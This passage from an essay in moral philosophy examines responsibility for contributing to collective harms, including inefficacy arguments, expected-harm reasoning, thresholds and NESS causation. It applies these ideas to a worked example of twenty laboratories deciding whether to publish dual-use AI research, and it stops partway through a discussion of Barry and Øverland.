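# Moral responsibility for making a collective harm more likely without deciding it, and the release of dual-use AI research

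## What it means to make a shared harm more likely without deciding it

A collective harm comes about only when enough people do a certain kind of thing. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) gives the everyday examples of a lawn that loses its beauty when enough people walk across it and a traffic jam that forms when enough people drive to work. In both cases, the result would be the same without any one of those people. Moral philosophers disagree about whether a single contributor does anything wrong, and about how far that contributor is responsible for the result. The same questions apply to people who publish artificial intelligence (AI) research or release AI models, because a serious misuse may draw on the work of many groups, none of which made it possible alone.

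Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a method that helps an AI model find flaws in software is useful to engineers who repair those flaws and to criminals who exploit them. Such a capability can be released in several ways. A competent team can rebuild a method from a paper that describes it, and can skip most of that work if the code is also published. In an open-weight release, the developer lets people download the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model over the internet, so it can still block a user or withdraw the service. A malicious group may need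 to combine a technique from one laboratory with a tool from another, so that each release looks harmless on its own.

### The twenty laboratories

Suppose that twenty laboratories each have one AI research result and must choose whether to publish it. Every result has legitimate uses, but once a certain number are public, someone combines them in a misuse that kills 10,000 people. We call this number the harm threshold, T. If fewer than T results are public, no harm occurs.

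In version A nobody knows T, and every whole number from 1 to 40 is equally likely. If n laboratories publish, the misuse happens when T is n or less, so the probability of misuse is n/40. Each publication raises that probability by 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points, however many others publish. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by the probability that the act brings it about, so each publication adds 10,000 × 0.025 = 250 expected deaths. If all twenty laboratories publish, the probability of misuse is 50 percent, because half the possible values of T are above twenty, and the expected toll is 5,000 deaths.

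In version B everyone knows that T is 15. Fourteen publications are harmless, fifteen kill 10,000 people, and twenty kill the same 10,000.

A decisive act is one without which the harm would not have occurred, given what everyone else did. If exactly fifteen laboratories publish in version B, each act is decisive, because removing any one leaves fourteen, which is too few. If all twenty publish, no act is decisive, and the deaths are an overdetermined harm, one with more contributions than were necessary. Gunnemyr notes that an act can also affect when or how an outcome occurs, but he uses "making a difference" for whether it occurs, and decisiveness also concerns whether the harm occurs. If the twenty laboratories publish one a week, the fifteenth publication sets off the misuse, but without it the sixteenth would have done so a week later. The fifteenth laboratory's act changed only the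 date of the deaths, so it was not decisive.

A risk threshold is the probability of harm above which imposing a risk on other people is wrong. It is a moral standard, whereas T is a fact about what the misuse requires. If the correct risk threshold were 1 percent, a single laboratory in version A would exceed it by adding 2.5 percentage points. If it were 5 percent, no single laboratory would exceed it, although the twenty together would impose a 50 percent risk.

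One simplification in the example is the sharpness of T. It makes both versions triggering cases, in which a single contribution would bring about the harm, though nobody may know which one. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a fishing village of this type, where each extra fish caught makes no difference until, at some unknown point, one more leaves the stock unable to recover. Real harms may lack a sharp cutoff. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, concerns such harms, where it may be indeterminate whether a given total of contributions is harmful at all. An attack that either succeeds or fails is closer to the fishing village, but we should not expect to find an exact value for T.

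The other simplification is that no outsider can supply a missing result, so a laboratory that holds back leaves one result fewer in public. In practice, an outsider often can. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses Bernard Williams's story of George, a scientist offered a job in chemical weapons research. If George refuses, another scientist will take the job and do equivalent work, so his accepting makes no expected difference to the weapons. A laboratory might likewise defend publishing a result by saying that someone else would publish it anyway. This replacement problem is different from having too many contributors, because only one scientist does George's job, while in version B all twenty laboratories may publish.

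### Three ways to make a harm more likely

People say of very different acts that they made a harm more likely without deciding it.

Sometimes the harm threshold, T, has a definite value that nobody knows, as in version A. Suppose all twenty laboratories publish. There is a 50 percent chance that T is above 20 and nobody dies. There is a 47.5 percent chance that T is from 1 to 19, in which case 10,000 people die and no act is decisive. In the remaining 2.5 percent of cases, T is exactly 20 and all twenty acts are decisive. Each laboratory therefore has a one-in-forty chance of being decisive, and either all of them are decisive or none is. If investigators later learn that T was 12, they can tell every laboratory that it had this chance but that its own publication changed nothing.

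The 2.5-point increase in the probability of the misuse exists only relative to what the laboratories could know. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, point out that in a deterministic world an act raises the probability of an outcome if and only if the outcome depends on the act. Here T was 12 and there were nineteen other publications, so the probability of the misuse, given all the facts, was already 100 percent.

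Now suppose instead that there is no T to discover. Each public result adds 2.5 percentage points of real chance, so with twenty results public, the chance of misuse is 50 percent. The misuse happens, and 10,000 people die. If laboratory seven had held back, the chance would have been 47.5 percent. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, holds that where an outcome is a matter of chance, there is no truth about how it would have turned out. In his example, a psychopath considers setting up a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. If he did so, billions of people might die, but it is not true that they would. Hájek counts such statements about what would have happened as false, while Robert Stalnaker, whose rival view he discusses, counts them as indeterminate. On either view, nobody can truly say that laboratory seven's act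 decided whether the 10,000 people died.

Setting up the device is still plainly wrong, which Hájek takes to be a problem for any theory that judges acts only by what would have happened. Similar problems arise for harm and responsibility. Philosophers often hold that an event harms someone to the extent that the person would have been better off without it. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, this account, combined with the standard approach to counterfactuals, makes the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Hoffmann-Kolss (2024) makes a similar point about causes. If responsibility for an accident requires having contributed causally to it, then indeterminacy about the cause can make it indeterminate who is responsible. The figures for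 each laboratory are the same in the coin case as in version A, 2.5 points and 250 expected deaths. But in version A an investigator who learned T could tell whether an act was decisive, whereas in the coin case, if Hájek is right, there is no such fact to learn.

The remaining possibility is that enough others contribute anyway. If nineteen laboratories in version B are certain to publish, the misuse is certain whatever the twentieth does, so the twentieth does not make it any more likely. It does make the harm more secure, meaning that more would have to be different for the harm not to occur. With nineteen publications, five laboratories would have had to hold back to save the 10,000, and with twenty, six would. Gunnemyr and Touborg think that such a change can give a laboratory a reason to hold back, even though doing so has no chance of preventing a death.

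A laboratory deciding on an actual release will rarely know which of these situations it is in. It may not know how much information a misuse requires, it may be a matter of luck whether anyone willing to attempt one appears, and other groups may already have published more than enough. The phrase "a small increase in risk" doesn't distinguish between these situations, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

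### Wrongdoing, blame and repair

If the 10,000 people die, one can ask whether a laboratory that published acted wrongly, whether it is blameworthy, and whether it owes an apology, compensation or other repair, and the answers may differ.

Wrongness concerns the choice, which can be judged from two standpoints. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, imagines a respectable doctor who hands you pills that are poisonous, though you have no way of knowing it. You ought to take them in the subjective sense but throw them away in the objective sense. Similarly, an act can be judged ex ante, by its prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what happened. If T in version A is really 35, a laboratory that published added 250 expected deaths ex ante and no deaths ex post. Kagan condemns acts whose expected results are bad, though he notes that most such acts in triggering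 cases will actually have good results overall. He writes that they "should not be done" but does not call them wrong, which leaves open what sort of condemnation this is. Such condemnation is usually pro tanto, meaning that other reasons, such as a large medical benefit from the same result, may outweigh it.

Blame also depends on the agent's attitude. Gunnemyr considers two assassins who independently shoot the same victim through the heart at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim. If blame for a death required a decisive act, one could blame each assassin only for attempted murder and not for the death, which Gunnemyr finds an unattractive conclusion. He also doesn't think that causing a harm is enough for blame, since a person may act under coercion or in ignorance. On the view he develops with Caroline Touborg, someone is blameworthy for a harm when their poor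 quality of will, roughly a failure to care about the harm as they should, is a cause of it. Suppose one laboratory commissioned a competent safety review and received a mistaken all-clear, while another ignored its reviewers' warnings. Both may have contributed equally to the deaths, but only the second seems blameworthy for them. It could be criticized for its carelessness even if T were 35 and nobody died.

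A person can owe repair for a harm without having done anything wrong. Nefsky (2015), in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Two people go on a picnic, and while one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a bed of flowers by spreading the blanket over it. The one who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, but on Kutz's view still owes the gardener some response, because the picnic was a joint undertaking. Nefsky is willing to suppose this, but observes that it gives no reason to think the person should have acted differently. Similarly, all twenty laboratories might owe something to a fund for the victims' families, but that alone would not settle whether any of them should have held back.

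Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, distinguishes retrospective from prospective responsibility and argues that a person can have prospective reasons to avoid contributing causally to a harm even when the contribution makes no difference. A laboratory deciding whether to publish needs prospective reasons because it must decide before any harm has occurred.

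### The inefficacy argument

The standard challenge to finding any wrong in such a contribution is the inefficacy argument. Stated for wrongness, it runs:

1. An act is wrong because of an outcome only if it makes a difference to that outcome.
2. This act makes no difference to the outcome.
3. So this act is not wrong because of that outcome.

If all twenty laboratories publish in version B, the director of laboratory seven can point out that 10,000 people die whether or not laboratory seven publishes, and can conclude that their deaths do not make its publication wrong. The other nineteen directors can say the same. Publishing might still be wrong for another reason, such as a promise to a partner to keep the result private. Gunnemyr states the argument in terms of reasons. If a harm will occur whether or not you act, it gives you no reason for or against acting. This is a strong conclusion,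 because it means the deaths do not count at all against the laboratory's wish for a publication, however trivial that wish is.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion, at least in part. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), an online essay, bluntly defends it for the case where everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway. It argues that trying to cooperate is pointless if nobody will join, and that the fault lies with "the bad actors". On this view, a theory has a problem only if people who all successfully follow it bring about a disaster together. That seems right about what a lone careful laboratory among nineteen reckless ones could achieve by holding back. But premise 1 makes it hard to say what the reckless ones did wrong. Each of them can also point to nineteen other publications, so by that premise none of them acted wrongly because of the deaths either.

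Gunnemyr and Touborg rely on a principle that rules this result out. If a group brings about a worse outcome when a different pattern of behaviour would have brought about the best one, then at least one member failed to do what they had objective reason to do. The twenty laboratories are all in the same position, so if one of them had a reason to hold back, all did. Someone who accepts the inefficacy argument will reject the principle, but they must then accept that none of the laboratories had a reason to act differently, even though together they could have prevented 10,000 deaths.

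One can also accept the conclusion and leave the problem to governments. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2005 that an individual has no climate-related reason to give up a Sunday drive and should work to change the law instead. Gunnemyr replies that one person's political efforts will most likely make no difference to the law either, so the same argument would also excuse staying out of politics. A laboratory that publishes while calling for regulation would have to explain why this reasoning doesn't apply to its call.

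Most philosophers who write on the subject reject a premise, and four accounts of the wrong do so in different places.

One reply to premise 2 is that an act that might be decisive makes an expected difference, which Kagan calculates by multiplying the small chance of being decisive by the large harm. Strictly, this reply also requires changing premise 1 so that an expected difference is enough, because if T turned out to be 12, no single publication would have made an actual difference. The reply suits version A but not version B, where nineteen publications are certain, so the chance of being decisive is zero and premise 2 stands.

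Those who appeal to causal contribution reject premise 1. Each assassin's bullet helped to kill the victim although neither was necessary, and each laboratory's result may be among the causes of the misuse in the same sense. Which premise to reject is partly a matter of wording, because Gunnemyr also says that a contributor does make a difference to how secure the harm is.

People who locate the wrong in participation in a group also reject premise 1. The simplest version of their view is Derek Parfit's principle, which Nefsky quotes and criticises, that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This principle would condemn publication in version B if its defenders can explain why a superfluous publication belongs to the set. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, doubts that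 participation can explain the wrong unless the act could also influence the outcome. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, follows Nefsky in dividing the views by whether they look to what the act can do towards the outcome, rather than by which premise they reject. The appeal to expected results and Nefsky's own view, that an act can help without making a difference, fall on one side, and participation and fairness fall on the other.

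Risk imposition means exposing other people to a probability of harm, whether or not the harm follows. Someone who thinks this exposure is what makes publication wrong rejects premise 1 if "because of an outcome" includes the mere prospect of an outcome. If the phrase covers only actual outcomes, that person can accept the whole argument and still say that publication was wrong in version A, because it added 2.5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, even if T was 35 all along. In version B, once nineteen other laboratories are certain to publish, the twentieth adds nothing to anyone's probability of dying, and it is much less clear what risk it has imposed.

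## The chance of being the contributor who triggers the harm

The expected-harm account accepts the ordinary idea that acts are wrong because of the harm they do, but also counts the chance of doing harm. It needs no special principle for groups. Nye (2021), in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, points out that the same reasoning explains why people shouldn't speed through a residential area when they are late for work, even though they will probably hurt nobody. A laboratory that publishes in version A has a one in forty chance of being decisive, and on this account that chance counts against publishing in the same way.

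### From Parfit to the butcher's counter

Derek Parfit defended this reasoning in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he lists ignoring very small chances among several mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. His example, which Barnett (2020) quotes in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, concerns the engineers who design nuclear reactors. Suppose they ignored every chance of one in a million or less, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With a thousand such components in use, we should expect a catastrophe about every thousand days. Like the engineers, the twenty laboratories run their risk many times between them, even though each will publish only one result. If each ignored its own 2.5 percentage points, together they would reach 50 percent.

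In response to Parfit's chapter, Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens only when 25 have sold. A light on the counter is green until the 24th sale, then turns yellow to show that the next purchase will condemn 25 more chickens to suffering and slaughter. Any other purchase changes nothing. Real counters have no such light, so a customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering and death of 25 chickens, and the expected harm is that of one chicken. Kagan assumes that this suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, and concludes that the customer shouldn't buy.

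He then corrects a simplification in the story. Whether a customer is decisive depends on the day's total, not on their place in the queue. If the shop sells exactly 25 chickens, or exactly 150, every customer is decisive, because one sale fewer would have meant one crate fewer. If it sells 67, nobody is decisive, not even the person who bought the fiftieth chicken and so triggered the second order, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. A customer who knows nothing about the total has no reason to think it more or less likely to be a multiple of 25 than to leave any given remainder when divided by 25, so the chance of being decisive is still 1 in 25. The expected harm is the same for any crate size. If the butcher ordered 144 chickens after every 144 sales, each customer would have a 1 in 144 chance of harming 144 chickens.

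In the general form, n people perform an act. Together they produce a total benefit g, divided equally among the acts, and a total harm B, which is larger than g. One of the n acts triggers the harm, and nobody knows which. If we count B as a positive amount of harm, the expected value of a single act is

(1/n)(g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n)(g/n) = g/n − B/n.

Since B is larger than g, the result is negative. For the butcher's 25 customers, it equals the pleasure of one meal minus the suffering of one chicken. The term B/n is the whole harm multiplied by the chance of causing it, not a share of the harm. Kagan rejects assigning each contributor a share, because belonging to a group that does harm doesn't show that one's own act made a difference.

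The formula assumes that the n acts will bring about the harm. For the twenty laboratories, it gives B/n = 10,000/20 = 500 expected deaths, which is twice the correct figure for version A, because twenty publications there have only a 50 percent chance of reaching the harm threshold. If they do reach it, the chance that T was exactly twenty is 1 in 20, so the overall chance is half of that, the 1 in 40 we started with.

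The formula also assumes that, for all the agent knows, every act is equally likely to be the trigger. Critics have objected mostly to this assumption.

### Is the chance about one in n?

The butcher reaches a new threshold every 25 sales, so the day's total is never far from one. The laboratories face only one threshold, so a laboratory's chance of being decisive depends on how likely the total is to equal that threshold exactly.

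In version B, where everyone knows that T is 15, laboratory seven is decisive only if exactly 14 of the other 19 publish. If each of them independently publishes with probability p, the chance that exactly 14 do is 11,628 × p¹⁴ × (1 − p)⁵, where 11,628 is the number of ways to pick which 14 publish.

| Probability that each other laboratory publishes | Chance that laboratory seven is decisive | Expected deaths it adds by publishing |
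|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 222 |
| 0.74 | 20% | 2,040 |
| 0.98 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

None of these chances is close to the one in twenty, or 5 percent, that the formula gives. At a publication probability of 0.74, the expected number of other publications is almost exactly 14, and laboratory seven's chance of triggering the harm is four times the formula's figure. At 0.98, nearly all the others will publish, so its chance is almost zero.

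Even at 0.74, the misuse is more likely to happen without a decisive act than with one. If laboratory seven publishes, there is a 37 percent chance that the total falls short of fifteen and nobody dies, a 20 percent chance that it is exactly fifteen, and a 43 percent chance that it is higher and nobody is decisive. Kagan's argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because it judges the act by the probabilities at the time of acting.

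These figures rest on the strong assumption that the other nineteen laboratories choose independently, each with a known probability. Election researchers have argued about the same assumption for decades, and elections are where people have tried hardest to measure the chance of being decisive.

### What elections show about the estimate

*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates a voter's chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, using state-by-state forecasts from the week before. For each state, it multiplies the probability that the state would be necessary for victory by the probability that, if so, the state's vote would be tied. On average, a voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

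Even such small chances can matter, because a presidential election affects hundreds of millions of people. Nye imagines a candidate, an evil alien named Kang, who will enslave and torture everyone in the country if he wins, and who pays $50 to anyone who votes for him. With 326 million citizens and a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive, a vote for Kang has an expected harm of about 5.4 times what he would do to one person, which $50 could not justify. The 1 in 60 million figure is an average, and voters' chances vary widely. For a voter in Wyoming, where one party is far ahead, Nye uses 1 in 30 billion. This makes the expected harm of a vote for Kang five hundred times smaller, but a hundredth of a lifetime of torture still outweighs $50.

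Other writers put the chance so low that no realistic stakes could make up for it. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, in an election with 122,293,322 voters who each have a 50.5 percent chance of supporting her. The expected value of one vote for her is about 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. Barnett traces this number to the coin model. With more than a hundred million tosses, the result is almost certain to be very close to the average, so a lead of one percentage point is practically unbeatable. On Brennan's assumptions, the chance that the trailing candidate wins or ties is below 10⁻²⁶⁵², but real candidates who trail by a point in the polls often win. If we change 50.5 percent to exactly 50, the expected value of the vote rises to more than a million dollars.

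Barnett estimates the chance without using the coins. In her example, an election has a million other voters, and the trailing candidate has at least a 10 percent chance of winning. Barnett assumes that a favourite who fails to win a majority comes within ten points of the opponent at least half the time. In twelve recent US Senate races that the favourite lost, the gap was that small in all but one. The favourite therefore has at least a 5 percent chance of getting between 45 and 50 percent of the vote, a range that contains about 50,000 possible results. Barnett also assumes that an exact tie is at least as likely as any result in which the favourite does worse. The chance of a tie is then at least 5 percent divided by 50,000, which is one in a million, or about one divided by the number of voters. In general, the chance is at least 10u/N, where u is the probability of an upset and N is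 the number of citizens.

This lower limit applies only to elections with some real doubt about the winner. Toby Ord has proved a similar limit, which Gelman (2024) discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Gelman agrees that voting can be rational in a close race, but he notes that about 15 to 20 million Californians vote in a presidential election and that the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million.

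Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, agree with Barnett that people have dismissed the chance of being decisive too quickly, but they object to his assumption about ties. Suppose polls put the favourite at 52 percent, but 4 percent of voters will do whatever a certain guru tells them, and he may change his mind. The favourite will then get about 52 percent or about 48 percent, and a tie is less likely than either. A terrorist attack just before the vote could have the same effect, as could a group of voters whom pollsters either counted properly or missed entirely. Liron and Enoch cite evidence that such things happen, including 2016 polls that included too few white voters without college degrees. They don't estimate how often such things happen, so their objection weakens Barnett's conclusion for particular elections but doesn't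 show that the chance of being decisive is usually small.

Laboratories watch one another and follow the same conference rules, so their decisions are more like those of the guru's followers than like independent coin tosses. Suppose one rule determines whether all nineteen other laboratories publish, with a 74 percent chance that they all do and a 26 percent chance that none does. Each still has a 74 percent chance of publishing, but it is now impossible for exactly fourteen to publish, so laboratory seven's chance of being decisive falls from 20 percent to zero.

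Uncertainty about the others' behaviour can also raise the chance. If laboratory seven has no idea what p is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then the number of other laboratories that publish is equally likely to be anything from zero to nineteen. The chance that exactly fourteen publish is 1 in 20, which is Kagan's figure. So "about one in n" is correct for an agent who treats every value of p as equally likely. Even a little doubt can greatly increase the expected harm. If laboratory seven is 90 percent sure that p is 0.98 but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 0.74, publishing adds about 204 expected deaths, compared with 0.3 if it were sure that p is 0.98.

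### Buffers and evidence of a distant threshold

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, argues that people often know enough to put their chance of being decisive far below one in n. His main reason is that supply chains contain buffers, which absorb small changes in demand. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, quotes Budolfson's example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the rest as fuel for his stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if sales passed 18,000, so a precise threshold exists, but nobody who knows these facts would think one more purchase had a serious chance of being number 18,001.

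Hedden accepts this verdict on Richard's customers but denies that shoppers are in their position. A buffer moves a threshold but doesn't remove it, and if thresholds are further apart, crossing one should have a larger effect. Budolfson doubts that the larger effect always follows. For instance, cattle ranchers may respond to a bad year by raising the same number of animals but feeding them less. Hedden replies that lower profits this year mean smaller budgets next year, and may lead some ranchers to leave the business. He adds that to be confident of being far from a threshold, a shopper would have to know roughly where it is and how much everyone else will buy, not just that buffers exist. He thinks even industry experts don't know this about chickens.

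Hedden's point about ignorance also applies to the laboratories. If a security review established that T was between 30 and 40, twenty publications could not reach it, and no laboratory would have any chance of being decisive. But a laboratory would need such a review to rule out that chance, and a vague sense that misuse is difficult would not be enough. Hedden also allows an exception when someone sets the threshold to keep it away from demand, as Richard might. The equivalent for the laboratories would be a security agency that strengthened defences whenever the number of public results came close to T.

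His point about larger effects applies less well to the laboratories. A butcher who orders less often must order more at a time, but a misuse that requires more results need not be deadlier. Suppose T in version A could be any number from 1 to 400. The misuse would still kill 10,000 people, and each publication would add 25 expected deaths instead of 250. For the laboratories, then, a buffer does reduce the expected harm of a single act.

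It also reduces the harm that the laboratories can expect to do together. With T anywhere from 1 to 400, twenty publications create a 5 percent chance of misuse and 500 expected deaths, a tenth of the original toll. In *When is inefficacy objectionable*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues more generally that if buffers are a good reason for one person not to change their behaviour, they are usually just as good a reason for the group not to change, so the individual and collective verdicts don't conflict. This is true of version A, where the twenty contributions of 25 expected deaths add up to 500, but not of version B when each of the others publishes with probability 0.98. Laboratory seven then adds 0.3 expected deaths by publishing, while the group could save nearly 10,000 people by holding back.

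### Harms without a sharp trigger

Kagan's argument assumes that at some point one more act makes things worse, but some harms seem to have no such point. In a case he adapts from Parfit, a thousand people each control a switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current so slightly that the victim can't feel the change, but when all thousand are on, he is in agony. If no switch makes any difference to how he feels, there is no chance of being decisive, and the expected harm of flipping one is zero.

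Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. If asked whether he is in pain, the victim would say no with every switch off and yes with a thousand on. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, his answer could never change, so at least one step must feel different. The change may be as small as his reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might miss it when comparing two neighbouring settings, and notice it only when he compares each of them with having no current. But if some switches make a difference, a person who flips one has a chance of making things worse, and the calculation from the butcher's counter example applies again.

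In a reply to Kagan published the same year, Julia Nefsky accused him of dismissing the sorites paradox. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that no quantity of sand is a heap. Almost everyone rejects this conclusion, but it is hard to name the grain that made the difference. Nefsky thinks we likewise can't infer from the difference between no pain and agony that some particular switch made the difference. She also describes someone applying tiny increases in voltage to a voltmeter with a wide margin of error. When the needle finally moves to one kilovolt, the cause is probably a jolt or some other disturbance, and she denies that we can attribute the movement to the last increase.

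Nye replies that the voltmeter doesn't support the claim that a single increase can't make a difference. If a jolt probably moved the needle, the needle would probably have moved without the last increase, but there is still some chance that it wouldn't have. Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, makes the same reply about overfishing. Whether a fish stock recovers may depend on weather and luck as well as on the size of the catch. This makes the crucial fish impossible to identify, but there may still be one. He also thinks that the vagueness in many of Nefsky's examples comes from the words used to describe them. It may be vague whether a fish population has a "healthy ability to replenish", even though the number of fish and how fast they breed are definite.

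Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion with a different argument. Two pains can differ even if the victim can't tell them apart, just as two objects can differ in temperature when no thermometer registers it. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, and it isn't. So at least one switch changes the pain, whether or not the victim notices. This seems safer than Kagan's argument because it doesn't depend on the victim's reports. But some outcomes may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, as people sometimes feel about two very different careers. Then a series of steps could lead from a good outcome to a terrible one without any step being definitely for the worse. Hedden concedes that such cases have no trigger, but argues that a plausible theory of choice between outcomes on a par would still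 forbid contributing.

Hedden also describes a case that has a threshold but gives nobody a chance of being decisive. Infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip theirs, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One person can't turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so the expected harm of flipping a switch is zero whatever the others do. Hedden isn't much troubled by this, since he doubts we have a settled view of what people should do in such a strange situation. But the case disproves the claim that expected value accounts for every case with a threshold.

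None of this changes the laboratories' calculation much. Even if the misuse had no sharp cutoff, more public results would presumably make it more likely to succeed or more deadly. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell argues that in any collective harm either many contributions make small differences or a few make large ones, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. Suppose every public result from the eleventh to the twentieth made the attack kill 1,000 more people. If all twenty laboratories published, each could have saved 1,000 lives by holding back, and none would need to calculate its chance of being decisive.

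### When the threshold is already passed

The account faces a harder test when a contributor knows that their act won't trigger the harm. Kagan imagines a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who have reliable information that the butcher orders more chickens after every 25 sales and that 66 other people will buy one today. One more purchase would be the 67th, so it wouldn't trigger another order. The expected harm is therefore zero, and since the meal is pleasant, the expected value of buying is positive. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, can't object to the purchase unless it encourages other people to buy chickens. He thinks this may disappoint some readers but shouldn't trouble a consequentialist.

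A laboratory in version B that is certain the nineteen others will publish is in the same position, and even a benefit as small as one more line on a researcher's CV is enough to favour publishing. The order of events matters less than one might expect. Suppose fourteen results are already public, and five other laboratories have still to decide, each with a 0.98 probability of publishing. Laboratory seven would trigger the misuse by publishing now, but its choice would determine whether the misuse happens only if all five of the others then held back, which has a probability of about three in a billion.

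In some cases this way of thinking is plainly right. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) discusses an example of Nefsky's in which three strangers meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. One stranger has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth, so the third stranger has little or no reason to put it in.

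Few laboratories will be as well informed as that stranger. A laboratory that is 99 percent sure all the others will publish, and otherwise thinks each will do so with probability 0.74, still adds about 20 expected deaths by publishing. So in most actual decisions, the others' behaviour doesn't reduce a laboratory's own expected harm to zero.

But suppose that all twenty laboratories are certain that the others will publish, and all are right. By the expected-harm calculation, none of them has a reason to hold back, and 10,000 people die. Unlike the strangers at the vending machine, who could not have done better by acting differently, the laboratories could have prevented every death. If each laboratory had instead thought that each of the others would publish with probability 0.74, its own publication would have carried 2,040 expected deaths. As that probability rises from 0.74 to 1, the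 expected deaths fall to zero, so on this account a laboratory does less wrong by publishing the surer it is that the others will be reckless.

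## Contributing to a harm that one could not have prevented

Many philosophers think that an act can count against the person who did it even when the harm would have happened anyway. If all twenty laboratories publish in version B, no single laboratory could have saved the 10,000 people by not publishing. These philosophers therefore ask what each publication contributed to the deaths, and several begin with causation.

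### Causes that were not needed

Lawyers usually test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. This test fails when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, because it implies that neither fire caused the destruction. In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, which avoids this result. Under this test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set is a group of conditions that actually held before the outcome and were together enough to bring it about, and the condition is necessary if the others would not have been enough without it. Leaving out the second fire, the first fire, the dry timber and the wind were enough to destroy the house, but the timber and wind alone were not, so the first fire was a cause. The second fire was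 a cause for the same reason.

Laboratory seven's publication and any fourteen others are just enough for the misuse, and the fourteen alone are not, so laboratory seven's publication is a cause of the deaths. It belongs to 11,628 such sets of fifteen, though belonging to one is enough to make it a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other nineteen laboratories, so all twenty publications are causes, although none is decisive.

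This assumes that the attackers drew on everything public. If they read only fifteen of the papers, the other five were not causes of the attack, because Wright counts a set as causally sufficient only if it leads to the outcome through a process that actually took place. Similarly, if the laboratories publish one result a week and the attack follows the fifteenth, the last five come too late to have caused it.

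Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012) that a person is responsible for an outcome if they were a moral agent, their act was a NESS cause of it, and they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing, even if they could not have prevented the outcome. Laboratory seven could not have saved anyone, but on this account it is responsible for the deaths because it could easily have avoided being a cause of them. The same is true of the other nineteen laboratories. Sensibly, the two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment are also both responsible on this account. However, the NESS test only determines whether each laboratory was a cause, so a further theory would be needed to determine how responsible each one is.

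The test is harder to turn into advice. Gunnemyr and Touborg reject the proposal that you have a reason to do something only if doing it would cause a better outcome, because of a case they call The Lake. You, Vanessa and Walter each own a boat on a lake with a sensitive ecosystem. If two or more of you paint your hulls with a cheap, toxic paint, the ecosystem will collapse. All three of you use it. If you had chosen the safer paint, the other two would still have ruined the lake, so your choice would not have saved the ecosystem. The same is true of Vanessa and Walter. The proposal therefore implies that none of you had a reason to choose the safer paint.

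A defender of the causal view could answer that there are also reasons not to cause bad outcomes. Your toxic paint was a NESS cause of the collapse, and that may count against using it even if the safer paint would have made no difference to the lake. But someone who cares only about the lake may wonder why it matters whether you were a cause of the collapse.

### The chance of becoming a cause

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland give a forward-looking version of this answer in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016). *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) sets out their proposal and criticises it. In their example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the water, which rises until Robinson drowns. He would have drowned even without Tom's load.

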